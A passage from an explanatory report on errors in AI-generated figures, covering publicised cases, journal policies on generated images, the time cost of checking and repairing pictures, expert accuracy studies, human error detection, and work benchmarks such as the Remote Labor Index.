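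The likeness suggests that someone gave Driessen's diagram to an image model to redraw. If so, the errors resemble those that Lange and colleagues saw when GPT Image 2 repainted finished diagrams and added arrowheads. Even without these errors, the diagram may have been wrong for the page, because the page explained GitHub flow, a simple method with one permanent branch, while Driessen's method uses several.

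Microsoft removed the diagram in February 2026 after Driessen and others complained, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft uses plagiarized AI slop flowchart to explain how GitHub works*. Readers can still find it on the Internet Archive, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft caught plagiarizing graphics with AI slop*.

### A ruler with twelve divisions

The most recent case involves a cancer paper published online in the *Journal of Translational Medicine* on 22 December 2025. Two pages contain photographs of experimental samples beside a ruler. In November 2026 readers in China noticed that each centimetre on the ruler had 12 divisions instead of ten, and some concluded that AI had made the pictures. A reporter for the Beijing newspaper 新京报 checked the paper and confirmed the 12 divisions. The paper also misspelled the province of Hunan as "Human" in the authors' address.

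Readers need the ruler to measure the samples, but this one can be read in two ways. A sample as long as one marked centimetre is 10 millimetres long by the numbers but 12 by the divisions. Because volume rises with the cube of length, a tumour's volume would be about 73% larger by the divisions than by the numbers.

Central South University, whose hospital employed some of the paper's authors, had experts examine the laboratory records and raw data. On 19 November it announced that the paper contained fabricated or falsified data and figures. It reached the same conclusion about two other papers. It lowered the professional grade of two researchers and barred them from publicly funded research for ten years. Its notice doesn't mention an image generator, so the readers' explanation for the ruler remains a suspicion. Springer Nature, which owns the journal, had not answered the newspaper's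 questions by 17 November.

This case differs from the other four because the university found misconduct. Even if the ruler had been perfect, the photographs would still have been useless as evidence if the experiment behind them was false.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Readers prompted the correction or investigation in all five cases, and they mostly noticed the errors that were easiest to see. Four of the figures contained nonsense words. Anyone can tell that "continvoucly" isn't a word, but only someone who knows the subject will notice that an arrow points the wrong way. Many figures in InfoSceneBench passed on text but failed elsewhere, and figures like these would give readers no such warning. As models get better at spelling, nonsense words, the most useful sign of a careless figure, will become rarer even if wrong connections and counts remain.

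The number of known cases, $C$, depends on three things:

$$C = N \times e \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of published generated figures, $e$ is the share of them that are wrong, and $d$ is the share of the wrong ones that someone notices and reports. Five reported cases would be consistent with ten wrong figures if readers report half of them, and with 500 if they report one in a hundred. $N$ is also unknown, partly because few authors say which tool they used. Of the five figures, only the rat had authors who named their tool.

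The known cases also misrepresent how common each kind of error is, because $d$ depends on the kind of error. Suppose 100 published figures have garbled words and another 100 have reversed arrows. If readers report 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, the public record will contain 20 cases of garbled words and two of reversed arrows, although the two errors are equally common.

Publicity adds a further bias. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and failures involving AI, documents the weather map mainly through press articles. A wrong bolt count in a pump manual probably wouldn't make as good a headline as "Whata Bod". Journals publish retraction notices, but websites can replace a picture without telling anyone. This matters because AI images of imaginary things are also spreading through online teaching and reference material, according to Laboratory News' *When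 seeing is no longer believing* (2026).

The cases also give little information about the newest models. Midjourney's rat dates from early 2024, and the models behind the other figures are unknown and could have been old or cheap.

### What publishers allow

Journal publishers had started writing rules on generated images before the rat appeared. *Nature* announced in June 2023 that it would not publish such images, with a few exceptions. Its publisher, Springer Nature, still had such a rule in November 2026, when IT之家 summarized it in a report on the ruler.

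*PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, enforced a similar rule in July 2026 when it retracted a commentary on the ageing brain from September 2025, as *谁的锅* (李 and 梅, 2026) reported. The editors had noticed references that they couldn't verify. The authors admitted that they had used Microsoft Copilot to format the references and hadn't checked the result, and most of the dozen or so references turned out not to exist. The notice also listed a second breach of policy, the use of generative AI to make Figure 1. *PNAS* did not need to show that the figure was wrong, because its rule covers the use of the tool. Since the commentary also had false references, we can't tell whether the figure alone would have led to a retraction.

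The table compares these two rules with those of three other publishers, as they stood in the year given:

| Publisher | Figures from an image generator | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature, including Nature Portfolio (2026) | Not allowed in principle | Images with a clear legal source, content directly about AI, or images based on verifiable scientific data |
| *PNAS* (2026) | Not allowed | Studies of the software itself; authors are responsible for everything AI produces and must verify it |
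| *Science* (2024) | Not allowed without the editors' permission | Mainly papers about AI; authors must disclose the images when they submit |
| Elsevier (2024) | Not allowed, even in graphical abstracts | AI that is part of the research method, which authors must describe; cover art with permission |
| Frontiers (2024) | Allowed | Authors must check the figures for accuracy and name the tool and version |

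Publishers revise these policies, so authors should read the current version before submitting. Rules outside the journals can be much looser, as the Weather Service's position shows.

### Should journals ban generated figures?

The case for a ban is strongest for pictures that serve as evidence, such as photographs, microscope images and scans. Readers take them as a record of something that happened, but nobody can confirm that by looking at the picture. Li (2026), in *AI images are more convincing than ever*, argues that convincing fakes undermine trust in science. An editorial in 新京报, *“1厘米12格”，一张图撕掉论文造假遮羞布* (2026), adds that AI makes faking cheaper and harder to detect. Investigators could often trace an altered photograph to its original, but a generated picture may have none.

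A ban is also easier to apply, as the *PNAS* case shows. Editors who permit generated figures have to check whether each one is accurate, and someone has to pay for that work. Image generators also raise legal questions about the pictures in their training data, and Springer Nature's exception for images with a clear legal source reflects this.

The case for allowing checked and disclosed figures applies mainly to explanatory diagrams. A drawing of a pump or a signalling pathway isn't evidence that anything happened. It needs correct parts, labels and connections, and an expert can check these no matter who or what drew them. If authors disclose that they used a generator, reviewers know to look for invented labels and reversed arrows. A ban gives authors a reason to hide the tool, and if they do, editors lose that warning.

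Neither bans nor disclosure rules prevented the known failures. *Scientific Reports* published the bicycle figure despite a ban by its publisher, Springer Nature. Frontiers allowed generated figures if authors disclosed and checked them. The rat paper disclosed the tool, but the journal published the figure without resolving the reviewer's objection. The editorial in 新京报 on the ruler figure similarly argues that AI exposes weak review, and it calls for authors, institutions and journals to carry out the checks they are already responsible for.

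Journals have good reason to refuse generated pictures presented as observations, and to ask for raw data when they are in doubt. For diagrams, disclosing that a figure was generated helps only if the journal also requires a named person to check every label and arrow against the text, and refuses to publish until someone has settled any objections.

Both approaches are harder to apply to figures drawn by code. The *PNAS* rule covers AI tools that generate images or graphics, but it is unclear whether that includes a language model that writes TikZ for a person to check and run. An author who plans to submit such a figure should ask the editor first.

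## How does checking and repairing pictures change professional work?

An image model replaces much of the drawing with checking. A technical writer who generates the pump diagram spends little time placing lines, and instead compares the picture with the specification, decides whether to accept it, and corrects it if it fails.

### An example with assumed times

Suppose that drawing a figure by hand takes 120 minutes, and that generating one and checking it takes 20. Both times are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose also that 51% of generated pictures are wrong. That figure is borrowed from infographics, where Nano Banana Pro got 49% entirely right. If $g$ is the time to generate and check, $w$ the share of wrong pictures and $r$ the time to put one right, the average time per figure is

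$$T = g + w\,r$$

If a wrong picture takes 40 minutes to repair, the average time per figure is 20 + 0.51 × 40, or about 40 minutes. If the writer has to throw it away and draw the figure by hand, the average is 20 + 0.51 × 120, or about 81 minutes. Both are less than the 120 minutes it takes to draw a figure by hand from the start.

The second method stops saving time once more than 83% of pictures are wrong, because 0.83 × 120 is about 100 minutes, which is all the time that skipping the drawing saves. Figures with many labels can reach that error rate. If a model gets 95% of labels right and its errors are independent, 87% of figures with 40 labels will contain at least one mistake. The average time per figure would then be 124 minutes, slightly longer than drawing every figure by hand.

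These calculations assume a checker who notices every error. The next table includes a checker who is assumed to catch 80% of wrong pictures and never reject a correct one.

| Method | Average time per figure | Figures published wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repair wrong pictures, perfect checker | 40 minutes | 0% |
| Redraw wrong pictures by hand, perfect checker | 81 minutes | 0% |
| Repair wrong pictures, checker catches 80% | 36 minutes | 10% |
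| Generate again until a picture passes, checker catches 80% | 34 minutes | 17% |

Less careful checkers appear to work faster because they spend no time repairing the errors they miss. An employer who measures only minutes per figure would therefore reward poor checking. Regenerating a picture until one passes is even faster but worse for accuracy, because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong picture to pass.

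Published errors also take time to correct. With repairs and the 80% checker, the writer saves about 84 minutes per figure compared with drawing by hand, but one figure in ten is published with an error. If correcting a published error takes more than about 14 hours on average, including reprints and calls from confused customers, there is no net saving. The true break-even point is somewhat higher because people who draw by hand also make errors, which the table leaves out.

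### What experts find when they check

Medicine has an unusually detailed record of how often generated pictures are wrong, because doctors and anatomists have rated them one by one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, reviewed 15 studies of this kind. Five of them give an idea of the range:

| Subject | Image tools | Raters | Result |
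|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and malformed hearts | DALL-E 3, 110 pictures | 33 health professionals | 80.8% had wrong or invented anatomy, 85.2% had wrong text, 78.1% were unusable for teaching |
| Corneal transplants | DALL-E 3 and a specialised illustration tool | 4 reviewers | The two tools scored 29.2% and 37.5%, and human-made pictures 97.1% |
| Laser eye surgery | The same two | 4 corneal surgeons | The tools scored 32.8% and 38.9%, and human-made pictures 95.6% |
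| Skull and face | Four models, 736 pictures | 4 reviewers | All four made important errors in complex details |
| Heart, kidney and brain | Copilot, Microsoft Designer, Gemini and Freepik, 12 pictures | 1 radiologist and 2 anatomists | Gemini did best on complex structures, but accuracy fell as structures became more complex |

Seven of the 15 studies date from 2024, when DALL-E 3 was among the leading models. Image models spell far better now, so the 85.2% is out of date, and the anatomy figures probably understate how well current models draw anatomy. But studies from 2026 still report large differences between models and between parts of the body, and Wang and colleagues consider the prompts, models and scoring methods too varied to combine into a single accuracy rate.

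The errors include both wording and structure. *Dall-E in hand surgery* compared three OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o drew the right number of fingers and a reasonable layout of the hand muscles, but misspelt several names, put some on the wrong structure and misplaced tendons. People also have to correct some pictures by hand. In one of the 15 studies, which tried to produce the faces of patients with two conditions, the models could show hypothyroidism, which affects both sides of the face alike, but clinicians had to edit in the single drooping eyelid of Horner syndrome.

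Experts don't always agree on which pictures are good enough. In *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, eight radiologists rated teaching images of children's heads and necks. GPT-5 made at least one image that at least one radiologist accepted in 19 of 22 scenarios, but it made an image that at least seven accepted in only four. If a hospital relies on one reviewer, the number of generated images that get into its teaching material could depend heavily on who that reviewer is. In another of the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, senior ophthalmologists were harsher than junior ones.

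Results are similar in architectural history, which requires a different kind of exactness. Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, gave five image tools 30 prompts for styles, building types and standard elements, and collected four pictures per prompt from each tool. Two architectural historians scored the pictures against criteria set beforehand. On average, 42% of the pictures were accurate, ranging from 32% for the worst tool to 52% for the best. Pictures of common subjects were accurate 2.7 times as often as pictures of rare ones, just as models spell common words better than rare ones. The tools included DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3, so these numbers are old too.

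### Why wrong pictures get past the checker

A generated picture can look polished and still be wrong. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, graders compared six image generators with a control set. DALL-E's pictures matched the control for detail and clarity, scoring 2.00, apparently the highest possible mark, but they scored 0.89 for legibility and 0.80 for anatomical accuracy. DeepSeek's pictures scored 1.99 for detail and clarity but only 0.18 for legibility. Readers can often tell from the roughness of a hand-drawn sketch that its content is provisional, but these pictures gave no such sign. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide for scientists, calls this gap between polish and correctness the central problem with AI-made figures.

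People can look at an error without noticing it. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, tracked the gaze of 59 people through their webcams while they judged whether AI had altered photographs. In some pictures the AI had replaced an object with a plausible substitute, such as a dog with a cat, and in others with an absurd one, such as a dog with a toaster. People looked at the altered area in 81% of the 1,704 trials with altered pictures, but gave the right answer in only 49%, about what guessing would achieve. The size of the alteration mainly affected whether people looked at it. Whether they then recognised it depended mostly on plausibility, and an absurd substitute roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

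Even experts can miss things they are not searching for. Deng cites a 2013 experiment in which radiologists searched for small growths in lung scans with a picture of a gorilla inserted. Of the radiologists, 83% failed to report the gorilla, although most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. A proofreader who is looking for misspelt labels may miss a reversed arrow in the same way.

Errors in how things work seem harder to spot than errors in how they look. A functional flaw is something that couldn't work as shown, such as a pump whose outlet leads nowhere or a circuit that doesn't close. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people judged whether pictures were real or generated, and the researchers sorted the generated ones by type of flaw. Of the pictures with functional flaws, 32.8% were close to indistinguishable from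 real photographs, meaning that between 40% and 60% of viewers' answers were correct. The share was 21.4% for anatomical flaws and 22.4% for stylistic flaws.

Viewers in both experiments had nothing to compare the picture with, so the results are a fair guide to the work of a technical editor only when the editor lacks a good specification. An editor who sees a pump with five bolts can't tell from the picture alone that it should have four. *Learning ophthalmic anatomy with AI-generated visual resource* makes the same point about the eye, whose structures are so small and crowded that beginners struggle to spot subtle errors without an accurate picture beside the generated one.

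Someone checking a picture may need more than the prompt. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation make charts with ChatGPT, in 60 sessions with no time limit. One task was to show a film investor which genres perform better. A chart of total earnings by genre could be neat and correctly plotted but still mislead the investor, who needs the return on each dollar spent. ChatGPT also switched between sums, averages and medians from one session to another, and sometimes didn't mention which it had used. A checker can't find that kind of error from the picture alone, because it happens before the chart is drawn. Participants did little to verify the results, and some of their attempts to repair flawed charts failed. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose novices, so an information designer would probably do better.

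### How many errors do people catch?

The 80% catch rate in the worked example may be too high. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 people looked for 12 errors that researchers had planted in AI-assisted writing, including invented citations and faulty arguments. They caught 54% on average, and the best of four groups working under different conditions caught 61%. Finding a false citation in text is a different skill from following a label line in a figure. But if a checker caught only 54% of the wrong figures, 23% of all figures in the example would be sent out with errors instead of 10%.

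People report more checking than these results suggest. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness that generative AI makes mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked its output, for example against other online sources. Online sources work for checking a date or a quotation, but they are little help with a picture of a pump whose design appears only in the manufacturer's own drawings. The survey answers also don't show how thorough the checks were.

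Software can do part of the checking, but it does better when told which figure to examine. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) tested six AI models as reviewers of 31 scientific manuscripts in which a figure contradicted the text. With no special instructions, the models diagnosed the contradiction in 4.3% of reviews. Naming the figure, without mentioning that anything was wrong with it, raised this to 20.4%. Telling the models to check for contradictions made no reliable difference. Models given only the manuscript's text could not find contradictions that existed only in the drawing.

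Telling these models where to look therefore helped them more than telling them to be careful in general. The same may be true of people, but the experiment didn't include any. In the eye-surgery studies, ChatGPT-4o gave the AI-made pictures much better marks than human experts gave the same pictures, so a model's favourable grade isn't a substitute for an expert's.

### Every repair needs another full check

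The editing tests showed that a correction can undo something that was right before. *ImageRSI* (2026) describes a system that checks its own pictures and repairs them. In one example, the system told the generator only that the first picture had failed. The second picture still contained the original errors, showed three assistants, and failed two requirements that the first had met. Over the whole test, such vague feedback raised the success rate by only 3.2 percentage points. Specific feedback worked better in that example and one other, where an instruction that described the exact defect and also excluded it through the negative prompt produced pictures that passed every check.

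The checker therefore has to diagnose the fault well enough to describe it, which takes longer than noticing that something looks off, and then inspect the whole picture again after the repair. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes an automatic version of that second inspection, used to select training examples for a system that rewrites prompts. An example is kept only if the original fault is gone, everything the user first asked for is still there, and no new fault has appeared.

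The first picture of the pump diagram needs 15 checks. If it takes two corrections to get an acceptable picture, and the writer checks each new version in full, the total is 45. Thirty of those checks are on pictures that may look almost identical to one already checked, so the writer is likely to be less attentive and could miss a label that has lost a letter. With a figure drawn by code, the writer can compare two versions of the file and see which lines have changed.

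In the worked example, the 40 minutes for a repair would have to cover everything from a colour change that might take ten minutes to a misplaced valve that could take several rounds and still need redrawing by hand.

### Paid commissions and the Remote Labor Index

Tests on single pictures leave out most of a professional's job, which includes reading the client's files and delivering something the client can use. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 real freelance projects from the Upwork platform. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects come from 23 fields, including design, architecture and computer-aided design (CAD), and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation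 rate is the share of projects accepted.

The rate has risen very quickly:

| When | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Under eight months later | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported the first result. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest, along with rates of 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates are averages across all fields, including audio and data work, so they don't show how many drawing projects passed.

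The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes two projects in which AI models fell short on exact work. One client wanted a dimensioned floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. Another client wanted an existing ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the claws that hold the stone were crude on close inspection. The Center considers neither of Fable 5's deliverables for these projects good enough to accept as finished work.

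The checker needs the right software as well as the specification. The bathroom picture would pass on its own, and someone has to open the 3D file to find out that it doesn't match. The Center built an automatic judge to do this. For GPT-5.5, it estimated an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators found 6.25%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. A critic agent that reviewed each draft and sent it back for revision improved the work, so imperfect checking has some value when a person makes the final decision.

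At an automation rate of 41.3%, a client saves less than 41.3% of the cost, because the client has to check which projects succeeded. For an 11.5-hour job, if the agent's time is free and a freelancer redoes every failure from scratch, the client benefits only if checking takes less than 0.413 × 11.5, or about 4.7 hours. Checking most pictures takes far less time, but verifying every dimension in a set of engineering drawings might not.

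Scale Labs analysed the first agents' failures and found amateurish quality in 45.6%, incomplete work in 35.7%, and inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views, in 14.8%. Those agents used older models, including OpenAI's first GPT-Image model. The few successes were concentrated in a handful of areas, including logos and advertisements.

### GDPval and Epoch's work tests

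*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an earlier OpenAI study, reported more favourable results. Its tasks covered 44 occupations and were based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models were approaching experts in the quality of what they delivered. The study also examined whether models working under human supervision could be cheaper and faster than experts alone, the same question as in the worked example. The overall result averages over many kinds of work, so an engineer can't use it to judge how reliable the drawings are.

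The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in late 2025 probably comes largely from differences in their tasks. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often require several linked files, such as a model and pictures of it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider the tasks in both benchmarks well defined and relatively self-contained. They argue that progress on the benchmarks should come with real usefulness, but that a high score wouldn't mean a profession can be automated from start to finish. A technical writer, for example, often has to ask an engineer which parts matter before drawing anything.

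*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and scored them against the standards the group applies to its employees. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 designed a graphic with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple, clean chart. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) retested six models, including the newest two, and none met the employee standard.

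Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. A plain chart made from a table is easy to check because the numbers are already in a file. The designer's judgement about what to leave out is much harder to replace.

### Who uses image models, and for what

More than half of architecture practices use AI in projects, according to a 2025 report by the Royal Institute of British Architects cited in *Gen-AI-tecture* (2026). The figure covers all AI, not only image models. *Gen-AI-tecture* also cites a survey in which nearly 70% of architecture students used AI tools on their own, although more than 95% had no formal teaching in them. In another study it cites, students were especially keen on image tools for early design.

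*Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios* (2026) reports interviews with six architecture students in the sixth week of a course and a second round in the thirteenth, when students were finishing their designs. Participants valued the tools for ideas and speed in both rounds, but they also doubted the accuracy of some results and were reluctant to let AI replace their own judgement. Such a small group of students can't represent the profession, but using AI for ideas while relying on their own judgement makes sense, because a concept sketch has few requirements to check and the architect will redraw everything in CAD anyway.

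*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed 378 people who earn money from visual art, including illustrators and graphic designers, and found that 88% never use image generators in their work and 99% dislike generative AI. Inaccurate images are unlikely to be the only reason, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer. Neither this survey nor the architecture studies cover technical writers, whose figures have far more checkable requirements than concept sketches do.

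In medicine, Wang and colleagues recommend using generated pictures as drafts that an expert checks and corrects. *Beyond Pattern Recognition* argues that current systems are unsuited to replacing medical illustrators because they reproduce visual patterns without knowing how a body works, but it leaves open whether future systems could replace them. *Learning ophthalmic anatomy with AI-generated visual resource* describes a teaching exercise that uses the errors. Students compared generated pictures of the eye with accurate ones to find a deviation that teachers had selected beforehand. The exercise didn't noticeably increase the students' perceived workload, but experts had to vet every picture first.

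Uses like these benefit because $w$ is small and a missed error does little harm. A decorative picture for a manual's cover might have two requirements, a pump and a blue background. If a model meets each 95% of the time and errors are independent, about nine pictures in ten are right, and the wrong ones are easy to spot at a glance. At an assumed five minutes per attempt, getting a correct picture takes under six minutes on average. A mock-up can also settle which side of the pump to show before an engineer prepares the real drawing, and a fifth bolt in the mock-up does no harm as long as nobody copies it.

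Ball (2026), in *AI Image Generation*, finds the tools worthwhile. He used several image services from his own programs to make game graphics, backgrounds and restaurant posters. He reports that misspellings and extra fingers no longer reveal that a picture was generated, and that an agent is quite good at writing a prompt, checking the result and trying again. His pictures cost from a fraction of a cent to 15 cents or more each, but he warns that the cheapest model may not be the cheapest overall if most of its pictures are unusable. At those prices, nearly all the cost of the 20 minutes in the worked example is the person's time. Ball keeps that cost down by using the image model for the creative part and ordinary code for sizes, colour palettes and layout.
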